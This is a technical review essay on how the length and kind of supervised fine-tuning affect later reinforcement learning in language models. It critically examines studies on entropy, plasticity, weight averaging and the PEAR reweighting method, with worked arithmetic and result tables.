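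All four DeepSeek checkpoints gained slightly, by between 0.003 and 0.024. This fits the idea that higher accuracy protects a model, but the DeepSeek and Qwen models also differ in size and pretraining. Low entropy alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 5.8-epoch DeepSeek model improved with an entropy of 0.185, while the one-epoch Qwen model got worse with a higher entropy of 0.227.

Aphale and Liu summarize the contrast between Qwen and DeepSeek with rank correlations of −0.75 and +1.00, but the two correlations use different predictors. The Qwen correlation is between pass@1 before RL and peak pass@10 during it. The DeepSeek correlation uses pass@10 as the predictor, and it falls to 0.32 with pass@1.

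| Predictor before RL | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | −0.75 | +0.32 |
| Pass@10 | −0.54 | +1.00 |

The correlations for the two models still have opposite signs, but the contrast is smaller with either predictor. The DeepSeek correlations come from only four checkpoints, whose pass@10 after RL differed by about 0.04. Four checkpoints would line up in perfect order by chance once in 24 tries.

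### Two failed rescues

Aphale and Liu tried two ways to improve the 5.8-epoch Qwen model's performance after RL, each with one seed. First, they added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 during RL, but the model's peak pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461. The same penalty lowered the one-epoch model's peak from 0.824 to 0.684, so the longer-trained model still scored lower.

The experiments didn't test other penalty weights, and a weaker penalty might have worked. This kind of penalty is also designed to hold the model close to its SFT version, not to restore variety. If long SFT has already narrowed the model's outputs, the penalty tends to keep them narrow.

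The second attempt added label smoothing to the SFT stage, with a weight of 0.1. SFT then trains the model toward a probability of about 0.9 on each example token, instead of 1, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raises entropy, but mostly by making irrelevant tokens more likely.

Of all the models in the study, the smoothed model had the highest pass@1 before RL (0.600) and the lowest peak pass@10 during RL (0.214). Entropy alone is therefore not enough for RL to succeed. Silent groups don't easily explain the result either, because the formula gives fewer than 2% silent groups at an accuracy of 0.600.

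Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing added the wrong kind of variety by giving extra probability to tokens that don't lead to correct programs. That is plausible, but their formal argument implies that smoothing should lower the chance of a correct answer, while the pass@1 they measured more than tripled.

The pass@1 score of 0.600 before RL is hard to explain. A model that fully matched the smoothed target would choose a random token about once in every ten, so it could hardly finish a working 400-token program at a temperature of 1.0. Pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, so the model's pass@10 before RL must have been at least 0.600 on the same test. But it never exceeded 0.214 at any evaluation during RL, the first of which came at step 50. Either RL destroyed most of the model's ability within 50 steps or the two evaluations weren't comparable. Repeating the experiment with other seeds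 and the same evaluation before and during RL would show which.

### Does low entropy limit what RL can gain?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, make a wider claim, that RL buys accuracy by using up entropy and stalls when little is left. In RL runs on 11 pretrained models, accuracy R and average token entropy H followed the curve

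R = b − a·exp(H)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and training dataset. Most of the exchange happened early. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates brought 76% of the gain in accuracy and 73% of the loss of entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Aphale and Liu cite this work as showing that a model's initial entropy determines how far RL can take it. In the formula, however, accuracy at zero entropy is b − a, whatever the starting entropy. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a model with a starting entropy of 0.5 begins at an accuracy of 0.31, and one with a starting entropy of 0.1 begins at 0.47, but both have a ceiling of 0.50.

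The low-entropy model gains less because it has less entropy left to exchange. If SFT only moved a model along this curve, RL would narrow the gaps between models but not reverse their ranking. SFT would have to change a or b to cause a reversal. The main experiments can't show whether it does, because every run started from a pretrained model with no SFT.

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. When the answers a model already favours earn above-average rewards, RL makes them even more likely and the distribution narrows. Rewarding a correct answer that the model rarely gives widens the distribution. A very small share of tokens causes much of the narrowing. Limiting the updates on those tokens raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

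Cruder methods didn't help. A general entropy bonus brought no improvement, and a KL penalty on every token lowered accuracy, as it did for Aphale and Liu. It seems to matter where a model is uncertain, not just how uncertain it is. Too much uncertainty can also hurt. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion", in which random variation drowns out the learning signal.

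The RL settings affect how long the starting entropy lasts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the clipping limit, updates on rollouts from an older version of the model, and the variety of the training problems as influences. Whether a narrow SFT model and a broad one become more or less alike during RL may therefore depend on the setup.

Cui and colleagues say that their curve may not be universal, and later work supports that caution. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave answers random rewards and found that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell. They conclude that entropy doesn't determine performance. Cui and colleagues' formula for the change in entropy predicts no change on average under random rewards, but entropy fell with GRPO's clipping and rose without it.

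With ordinary rewards, the formula for the change in entropy is much better supported by evidence than the link between entropy and accuracy. Yu and colleagues compared six RL methods on two Qwen2.5 models. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, but the methods' accuracy didn't follow their entropy.

The clearest case was GTPO, which drove entropy close to zero early in training. It still scored 61.0% on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. The gap was wider on pass@64, where GTPO scored 85.6% with the smaller model and GRPO scored 93.0%. Each run had only one seed, but a gap that large suggests that low entropy may reduce the range of problems a model can solve more than it reduces accuracy on a single attempt.

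These studies varied the RL stage, while *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) varied the stage before it, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answers geometry questions about images. Two versions of the model went through different forms of SFT. A third was trained by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a larger model's probabilities guide it at each token. The distilled version began RL with roughly five to eight times the entropy of the other two.

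After similar GRPO training, the best accuracies were 53.6% for the distilled version and 53.8% and 53.1% for the two SFT versions. The distilled version had led on pass@16 by 2.0 and 5.2 points before RL, but afterwards all three were within 1.1 points of each other. Large differences in starting entropy had almost no visible effect on the final result. We would expect few silent groups here under the formula, since the SFT models already solved about 44% of the problems. The comparison is imperfect because distillation used all 2,101 training problems while SFT used only the 807 that the larger model had solved, and Shen trained with only one seed.

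A model that starts RL with much lower entropy can even finish ahead. In *DeReason* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an SFT model entered RL with an entropy of about 0.3, compared with about 2.0 for the pretrained model it came from. After RL, the SFT version averaged 43.8% on four reasoning benchmarks, while the version without SFT averaged 37.6%. The SFT version had also learned from another model's solutions, which probably explains much of its lead. The pretrained model's entropy fell steeply in the first 20 steps and eventually dropped below the SFT model's.

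## Does long SFT make a model's weights harder for RL to change?

RL can also fail when there is still a learning signal, if its updates no longer improve the model's answers. Liu and colleagues argue that long SFT causes this by reducing a model's plasticity, its capacity to improve through further training. To test this, they moved an over-trained model's weights partway back towards the original model's, then ran RL.

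After RL, the repaired model scored about as well as one whose SFT was stopped early. This is good evidence that the harm from too much SFT is reversible. It is weaker evidence about what causes the harm, because moving the weights also made the model less confident.

### Two epochs against 32

Liu and colleagues compared EvoLM-4B after 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples. They kept the learning rate constant and turned off weight decay to show the full effects of long training. The averages in the table cover five mathematics benchmarks and three others.

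| Measure | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Token entropy before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 pass@1 before RL | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Gap between pass@k and pass@1 | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Average score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

Fine-tuning for 32 epochs instead of two raised pass@1 on MATH-500 by 0.6 points but lowered pass@k by about 3.5 points. The 32-epoch model then gained 4.9 points from RL, while the two-epoch model gained 7.9, so the 32-epoch model went from slightly ahead to behind. On mathematics alone, the two-epoch model rose from 10.8% to 20.0% and the 32-epoch model from 11.8% to 17.5%.

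The three other benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice tests meant to test unfamiliar tasks. Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two and a little over 10% on MMLU-Pro. Both models scored below those levels on all three, even after RL. The differences between the models' scores may mostly reflect how often each gave an answer that the grader could read, so the mathematics results are better evidence.

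Developers normally use far fewer than 32 epochs. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), whose *EvoLM* project produced the base model, describe about three as the common choice. They tried 1 to 32 epochs on a 1-billion-parameter model, followed by Proximal Policy Optimization. Mathematics scores after SFT levelled off at around eight epochs, and the gains from RL shrank for the over-trained models. So the smaller gain isn't specific to GRPO or to Liu and colleagues' settings, but their comparison is little help in deciding whether to stop after two epochs or four.

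Fitting the SFT data almost perfectly doesn't always hurt either. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about invented biographies. Some questions required facts the model had memorised, and others required facts given in the prompt. They then used GRPO to train it on questions that needed both kinds of fact. As SFT went from 3,000 to 4,000 steps, the training loss fell from about 0.05 to 0.0004 and entropy fell by almost half, but the results after RL didn't get worse. That final loss is lower than that of Liu and colleagues' over-trained model. The RL task differed from the SFT tasks, which may have left the model more to learn.

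### Large gradients, small movement

Liu and colleagues found that during RL, the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the two-epoch model, but its weights changed less and its reward improved less. This is odd because a gradient measures how steeply the training objective changes as the weights change, so one might expect larger gradients to change the weights more.

The large gradients are evidence against a simple version of the silent-group explanation. Silent groups contribute to the gradient only through the small KL penalty, so a model that produced mostly silent groups should have small gradients.

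Part of the puzzle disappears once we consider the optimiser. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam. As Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, set out, Adam's step for each weight is roughly

learning rate × (running average of the gradient) / √(running average of the squared gradient)

If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator of the update both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. The step size depends more on whether the gradients consistently have the same sign. If they keep changing sign, they cancel in the numerator's average but not in the denominator's, and the weight barely moves.

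Sharp curvature could make gradients change sign in this way. Suppose the loss for a single weight is ½λx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, and a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.1, λ = 1 and x starts at 1, x falls to 0.35 after ten steps. If λ is 19.9 instead, the first gradient is about 20 times as large, but x jumps back and forth across the minimum and is still at 0.90 after ten steps. Above λ = 2/η, which is 20 here, the jumps grow and training becomes unstable.

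This would explain both the large gradients and the small movement, and Liu and colleagues say that over-training puts the model in a sharp region. But they infer this from a small number of weights that moved very far from their original values during long SFT, and they never measure the curvature. High confidence doesn't imply sharp curvature either, because the second derivative of −log p with respect to a token's logit is p(1−p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

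Researchers can measure how sensitive a model is to changes in its weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) adds small random changes to all the weights and measures how much the model's predictions change. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates the total curvature over all directions by sampling random directions.

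Rofin and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that sharpness makes a model rigid. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The sharper checkpoints changed more in their internal representations and lost more of their general abilities. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) similarly finds that long pretraining makes weights more fragile to later updates. So sharpness might hurt RL by making its updates more damaging, rather than by keeping the model from changing. But neither study tested RL after long SFT.

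Research on smaller networks hasn't settled what role curvature plays in plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues link plasticity loss to changes in curvature, while *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the disappearance of directions in which the loss function curves. *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness* (Koster and Kukla, 2024) reports that training methods that favour flatter regions of the loss function had no significant effect on plasticity.

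Rounding could also hide some of the movement. Models usually run on copies of their weights rounded to a 16-bit format called BF16. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of these 16-bit values stay the same from one RL step to the next, although almost every weight has a nonzero gradient. A change shows up only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. At Liu and colleagues' RL learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 would need about 78 typical steps in the same direction, and a weight twice as large would need twice as many. Long SFT made some weights larger, so if Liu and colleagues compared 16-bit copies, rounding would hide more of the movement in the 32-epoch model. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since few weights grew that much.

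A more basic problem with plasticity as an explanation is that Liu and colleagues define it by how well a model improves during RL, so "lost plasticity" partly restates the result. Lyle and colleagues measure it separately by training each checkpoint on new, randomly generated tasks for a fixed number of steps and comparing the final losses. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) also tests later learning directly, by giving two copies of a language model the same rewards, based on only one copy's answers, and then training both on a new task. A similar test on the two EvoLM checkpoints would show whether long SFT makes the model worse at learning in general or only at this RL task.

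### Moving the weights part of the way back

Liu and colleagues call their repair Rejuvenation. It needs the original model, the over-trained model and a small set of example responses:

1. **Average the weights.** Replace each weight with α times its over-trained value plus 1 − α times its original value. With the default α of 0.5, a weight that SFT moved from 0.02 to 0.06 goes back to 0.04.
2. **Find the overconfident positions.** Run both models on the example responses and pick the positions where their token entropies differ most. These were mostly connecting words in the reasoning, rather than facts or calculations.
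3. **Find the neurons responsible.** Estimate how much each neuron raises the logit of the token at each chosen position. For neurons that feed directly into the model's running internal state, this is the neuron's activation multiplied by the effect of its output weights on that logit. For the others, Liu and colleagues use a rougher estimate based on gradients.
4. **Reset those neurons.** For each position, take the top 1% of neurons, combine the lists, and return the weights of those neurons to their original values.

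The procedure took three minutes on one GPU for the 4-billion-parameter model. It lowered the average score before RL from 10.0% to 5.4%, the lowest of any version tested. After RL, the repaired model scored 17.5%, the highest in the main comparison. DFT, which instead changes the loss used during SFT, reached 15.2% after 32 epochs and the same RL.

The next table shows scores after RL for different versions of the repair.

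| Starting model for RL | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs, no repair | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, no repair | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, averaging only | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| Averaging, reset top 0.5% | 20.3 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Averaging, reset top 1% | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| Averaging, reset top 2% | 19.9 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
| Averaging, reset top 4% | 18.3 | 13.0 | 15.6 |

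Averaging alone accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained. Resetting neurons adds half a point at the best setting but lowers the average score at two of the other three, so its benefit could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't report a control that resets randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether identifying the responsible neurons matters.

The exact amount of averaging matters little between α = 0.4 and α = 0.55. With no reset, every α in that range gave an average score between 16.6% and 17.0%, while 0.6 gave 15.8%. Applying the full repair to the two-epoch model raised its overall average from 17.0% to 17.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. The gain came entirely from the multiple-choice tests, where scores were close to or below chance.

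Liu and colleagues also tried the repair on Qwen3-8B, which they trained to handle customer-service requests in a simulated shop. These are the post-RL scores on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, along with the average for the three multiple-choice tests.

| Starting model for RL | Retail | Airline | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3 | 16.1 | 60.3 |
| Long SFT | 70.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 |
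| Long SFT, repaired | 77.0 | 17.5 | 60.5 |

The repair recovered most of the loss on retail tasks, the kind used in training. Liu and colleagues write that it matched or beat moderate SFT on both sets of tasks, but on retail it finished 1.3 points behind. On airline tasks, the over-trained model did best without any repair. Here the multiple-choice scores are well above chance, but they differ by less than a point. Liu and colleagues give no scores from before RL for this model, so we can't tell whether RL changed the ranking.

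### Is the problem in the weights or the outputs?

Averaging restored the model's gains from RL, so SFT hadn't permanently damaged it. But averaging weights also changes the model's outputs, so we can't tell from this result why the original weights were a problem. Averaging may have made the weights easier to train, but it also raised token entropy, which gives RL a wider range of answers to learn from.

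*POPE* attributes a similar failure to the model's outputs alone, which varied too little for it to explore. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions before RL lowered its entropy throughout RL. The model kept sampling nearly identical openings and solved fewer hard problems. Liu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by sampling the over-trained model's rollouts at a higher temperature, which varies the answers without changing the weights, but they don't report doing so.

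Averaging may also do little more than undo the extra training. It cancels half of the change that SFT made to the weights, and the result after RL matches the two-epoch model's 17.0%. A developer who saved an early checkpoint could start RL from it instead. Averaging is more useful when only the final checkpoint and the original model are available.

### RL recovers lost skills from only some checkpoints

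Jin, Luan and colleagues looked at many more checkpoints in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025). In their main task, a model gets four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. They also tested the model with these cards worth 11, 12 and 13, to see whether it had learned arithmetic that carries over to a new rule.

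With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the new rule peaked at SFT checkpoint 140 and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1200. Accuracy after RL generally didn't exceed the earlier peak.

GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B gave a similar pattern. These are some of the percentage accuracies on 234 test problems.

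| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before RL | Training rule, after RL | New rule, before RL | New rule, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.09 | 20.59 | 19.67 | 16.67 |
| 400 | 32.48 | 33.29 | 15.38 | 16.67 |
| 800 | 46.58 | 47.74 | 14.10 | 19.67 |
| 1300 | 60.70 | 57.26 | 17.95 | 8.55 |
| 1600 | 67.52 | 73.08 | 12.82 | 9.83 |

Before RL, checkpoint 1300 beat checkpoint 800 under both rules. After RL, it still led under the training rule but trailed by 11 points under the new one.

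Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance. But accuracy under the new rule rose at all eight tested checkpoints from 400 to 1100 and fell at all eight outside that range, which would be unlikely if RL had no consistent effect.

Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of rewards. They estimate that RL works when the SFT model solves about 40% to 80% of the training-rule problems, because its attempts then include enough successes and failures. Their Qwen results don't fit this estimate. From checkpoint 1200 onwards, the model solved 61% to 68% of those problems, which is within the range, yet RL made it worse under the new rule. Between checkpoints 400 and 700, it solved at most 35%, and RL helped.

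They found a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks after fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B on reasoning examples and running RL on mathematics. Scores on four tests of other abilities all rose when RL started from checkpoint 600 or 1400, and all fell when it started from checkpoint 2400. With the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT lowered the average score on six such tests from 55.3% to 51.1%, and RL raised it to 54.6%.

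Jin and colleagues also examined which changes to the weights mattered by splitting each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. Restoring the earlier strengths barely affected accuracy, while restoring the earlier directions had much larger effects, especially on Llama, where undoing the changes from RL lowered accuracy under both rules. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) similarly reports that giving an RL-trained model the directions it had after SFT reversed the benefits of RL.

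In one set of measurements, RL rotated the leading directions by only about one degree. A small movement in the right direction can have a large effect, so the small weight movement that Liu and colleagues observed is not enough to show that a model has become hard to change.

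## Does the gap between the examples and the model's own writing cause reversals?

Zhang and colleagues attribute reversals to the fact that another model usually writes the SFT examples, so SFT teaches continuations that the model being trained would rarely produce itself. They think some of that learning is wasted or harmful once RL begins. Their method, PEAR, gives such continuations less weight during SFT. In most of their comparisons, models trained with PEAR scored higher after RL than models trained with plain SFT.

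This mismatch probably makes SFT less useful. But reversals also occur between models trained on text from the same source, so the mismatch can't be the only cause. PEAR's success is ambiguous evidence because the method is close to a form of RL.

### How a correct example could teach a bad habit

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three tokens. Suppose the model that wrote the examples follows token A with B 90% of the time, and B with C 80% of the time, so it continues A with B and C 72% of the time. If the model in training would choose B only 10% of the time and then C only 20% of the time, it would continue this way just 2% of the time. Plain SFT makes A more likely because A led to correct answers in the examples. During RL, however, the model may follow A with different tokens and perhaps fail to reach a correct answer.

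SFT also teaches the model to write B after A and C after B, so the argument holds only if the model learns to start the solution more easily than it learns to finish it. This is more likely in long solutions, where one unusual step changes the context for every later step.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes a similar argument but doesn't conclude that SFT on another model's text is bad in general. When the examples are close to what the model would write, SFT can teach a skill efficiently, as a mild SFT run did in the paper's experiment. Problems come from narrow data or too much training.

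### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a standard correction for data that come from the wrong distribution. Let π(y) be the probability that the target policy, the model in training, gives to a response y, and β(y) the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. For any quantity f(y),

average of f(y) over the target policy's responses = average of [π(y)/β(y)] × f(y) over the behaviour policy's responses

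Suppose the behaviour policy solves a kind of problem with algebra 80% of the time and with a table 20% of the time, while the target policy uses algebra 10% of the time and a table 90%. Each algebra solution gets a weight of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and each table solution gets 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. In 100 examples, the 80 algebra solutions then count as 10 and the 20 table solutions count as 90, which matches the target policy's mix of solutions.

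The correction can't supply solutions that the behaviour policy never generates. It also becomes unstable for long responses, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004.

### How PEAR weights the examples

PEAR (Policy Evaluation–inspired Algorithm for Offline Learning Loss Reweighting) multiplies the ordinary SFT loss by weights of this kind. Its sequence-level version gives every token in a solution the same weight, π(y)/β(y).

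The token form, which is the default, gives each token its own weight. Let Δ be a token's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In a solution of T tokens, the weight of token t is

γ^(T−t) × Δ(t+1) × Δ(t+2) × … × Δ(T)

The product leaves out the token's own ratio, so the weight depends on how plausible the rest of the solution is under the model, given this token. The discount γ, set to 0.999, shrinks the weights of tokens followed by a lot of text.

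The block form divides the solution into blocks of, say, four or eight tokens. Every token in a block shares one weight, which PEAR calculates from the text after the block.

If 200 tokens remain, the discount is 0.999^200, or 0.82. Suppose the logarithms of the later ratios average −0.01, meaning the model gives each later token about 1% less probability, on average, than the behaviour policy did. The product of the ratios is then e^(−2), or 0.135, and the weight is 0.11. If the logarithms average +0.005 instead, the product is e, or 2.72, and the weight is 2.2, so an average difference of about 1.5% per token changes the weight twentyfold.

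PEAR limits extreme weights by clipping the logarithm of each ratio to the range −0.08 to 0.3, and the logarithm of the final weight to the range −10 to 5. The table shows the resulting weights for the same two averages.

| Tokens remaining | Average log-ratio −0.01 | Average log-ratio +0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 (lower limit) | 55 |
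| 2,000 | 0.000045 (lower limit) | 148 (upper limit) |

PEAR therefore gives the last tokens of a solution about the same weight as plain SFT does, but tokens near the start of a long solution can get almost no weight or more than a hundred times their weight in plain SFT.

Clipping also changes which solutions PEAR penalises. If the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.005, the true ratio is 0.01 but the clipped ratio is 0.92. In the three-token illustration, the unlikely B and C would lower A's weight only to about 0.85. In practice, PEAR mainly penalises long stretches of text that are slightly less likely under the model than under the behaviour policy, rather than a single step that the model would almost never take.

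### Is PEAR a form of RL?

Offline RL learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts instead of new rollouts. Before clipping, the sequence form of PEAR does exactly this.

To see why, let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let Z be the share of the behaviour policy's answers that are correct. The dataset keeps only correct answers, so the average weighted SFT update for a problem is

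(1/Z) Σ β(y) R(y) × [π(y)/β(y)] × ∇ log π(y)

The two β(y) terms cancel. Because π(y) ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y), this leaves

(1/Z) ∇ Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum is the model's expected reward, which here is its chance of solving the problem. Weighted SFT therefore changes the model in the same direction as RL with a right-or-wrong reward, as long as the behaviour policy could have written any correct answer the model might write.

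The factor 1/Z is the same for every problem if the dataset keeps all the correct answers from an equal number of attempts at each problem. If it instead keeps a fixed number of correct answers per problem, the problems that the behaviour policy solved less often get more weight.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that when a model trains on its own correct answers, plain SFT updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, with right-or-wrong rewards. In that case every importance weight is 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that plain SFT on another policy's correct answers maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and that this bound gets looser as the model moves away from the policy that supplied the data. An earlier method, iw-SFT, uses importance weights to tighten the bound.

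The token form of PEAR is a less exact version of offline RL. Zhang and colleagues show that its weight estimates the reward the model can expect after writing a given token. The full correction would also multiply by the ratios of the tokens up to that point, to account for how likely the model is to get there. Without that factor, a late token can have a weight near 1 even if the model would never have written the solution's opening. The mismatch explanation is about this kind of text, which the model would never reach on its own.

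So PEAR may help by giving the model some RL before the main RL stage, rather than by correcting a mismatch. Its optional use of wrong answers fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the correct solutions with 50,000 wrong ones and trained the model to make those less likely, which further improved accuracy after RL. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a reason to expect this improvement: training without wrong answers keeps a model close to the policy that wrote the data, which limits its progress.

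If PEAR only did some of RL's work early, however, it should also raise accuracy before RL. It did on Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 32.5% on the logic puzzles with PEAR and 10% with plain SFT. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version of PEAR that did best after RL scored 20% before it, slightly below plain SFT's 22.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison between PEAR and plain SFT followed by more RL, which would be a useful control.

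### Results after RL

For the mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 100,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-8B, then trained them with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy after RL, in percent. Single-step weighting uses only the current token's ratio, clipped in the same way.

| Qwen3-Base model | Plain SFT | Single-step weighting | PEAR, token form |
|---|---|---|---|
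| 0.6B | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.7B | 23 | 18 | 26 |
| 4B | 39 | 38 | 44 |
| 8B | 36 | 30 | 41 |

PEAR raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all four models, while single-step weighting lowered it on three of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT should "weigh the future, not a single action". The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion-parameter one with every method, so the training settings may not have suited it.

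The largest improvement on a Qwen3 model appeared in a transfer test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on SynLogic puzzles, then ran RL and tested the models on a different collection, Enigmata.

| Qwen3-Base model | RL only | Plain SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| 8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Nearly all these scores are multiples of 1/107, which suggests a test of 107 puzzles. If so, the 25-point gain on the 1.7B model is well above its margin of error of about 11 points. The other three gains are smaller than their margins of error, though all four favour PEAR.

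PEAR also helped in other settings. With DAPO instead of GRPO, it beat plain SFT by 18 points on the SynLogic puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, PEAR raised the final score from 37.3% to 57.7% on one benchmark and from 16.7% to 29.6% on another. They also report that PEAR beat DFT and Proximal SFT in both mathematics and puzzles. The puzzle comparison shows PEAR's best configuration, but they say that even its worst run beat both other methods.

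That consistency is hard to reconcile with their detailed puzzle results for the 1.7B model, which list two versions of PEAR without saying how they differ. The first rose from 20% to 45% during RL. The second fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, finishing below plain SFT's 30%. If both rows are right, PEAR also produced a reversal. But the second version's pass@1 and pass@8 before RL are identical to PEAR's on the 4B model, so that row may contain a copying error.

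The size of the blocks also made a large difference on the 1.7B model.

| Form of PEAR | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@8 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 45.00 | 70.00 |
| Blocks of 4 | 60.00 | 83.75 |
| Blocks of 8 | 68.75 | 77.50 |
| Whole sequence | 57.50 | 67.50 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that blocks balance detail against stability. The sequence form can't distinguish between the tokens of a solution, but its pass@1 was 12.5 points higher than the token form's, a difference within the margin of error on 80 puzzles. Still, much of the benefit may come from choosing which solutions to learn from, and less from weighting individual tokens.

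PEAR needs the behaviour policy's token probabilities, which developers may not have if the examples come from a closed model. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried calculating the weights with other Qwen3 models instead of Qwen3-8B, which wrote the solutions. Every substitute led to better results than plain SFT, and Qwen3-32B matched the true behaviour policy on pass@1. This makes the method more practical, but it also raises doubts about whether PEAR works by correcting the mismatch accurately. If it did, using Qwen3-32B should have lowered accuracy somewhat, because its token probabilities had a correlation of only 0.73 with the true ones.

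PEAR might also discourage the model from learning anything new, because it favours solutions the model is already fairly likely to produce. To check, Zhang and colleagues counted words that often mark a change of direction in reasoning. The PEAR model used "wait" 1,540 times, compared with 1,691 for plain SFT, and "alternatively" 267 times, compared with 234. So PEAR didn't remove these habits, but we can't tell from word counts whether the model learned fewer new methods.

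### The largest mathematics gain started from a damaged model

PEAR's most striking mathematics results came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on solutions from its larger model. After further fine-tuning and then GRPO, it scored 36% on MATH-500 if the fine-tuning used plain SFT and 72% if it used PEAR.

But DeepSeek reports that this model scored 83.9% on MATH-500 before any of this training. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* was made by applying RL to the same starting model without more SFT, and its model card lists a similar score for the starting model, 82.8%. The next table compares that card's scores for the starting model with the scores after each pipeline. The last column gives DeepScaleR's own scores, as listed on the card of another model, *MathMind*.

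| Benchmark | Starting model | Plain SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO | DeepScaleR (RL only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8 | 36 | 72 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 28.8 | 1 | 14 | 43.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.9 | 20 | 56 | 73.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.3 | 13 | 41 | 50.0 |

By these figures, PEAR left the model worse than it started on all four benchmarks, and plain SFT left it far worse. PEAR's 36-point advantage on MATH-500 therefore comes from harming the model less than plain SFT did.

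The starting model's score depends on the test settings. Design for Online's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B* page cites a MATH-500 score of 68.7% from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which would put PEAR about 3 points ahead of the starting model. But the same page lists 22% on the 2025 AIME, where PEAR finished at 14%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the starting model's score under their own settings, so it's unclear whether PEAR improved on it, but plain SFT did serious harm by any of these figures.

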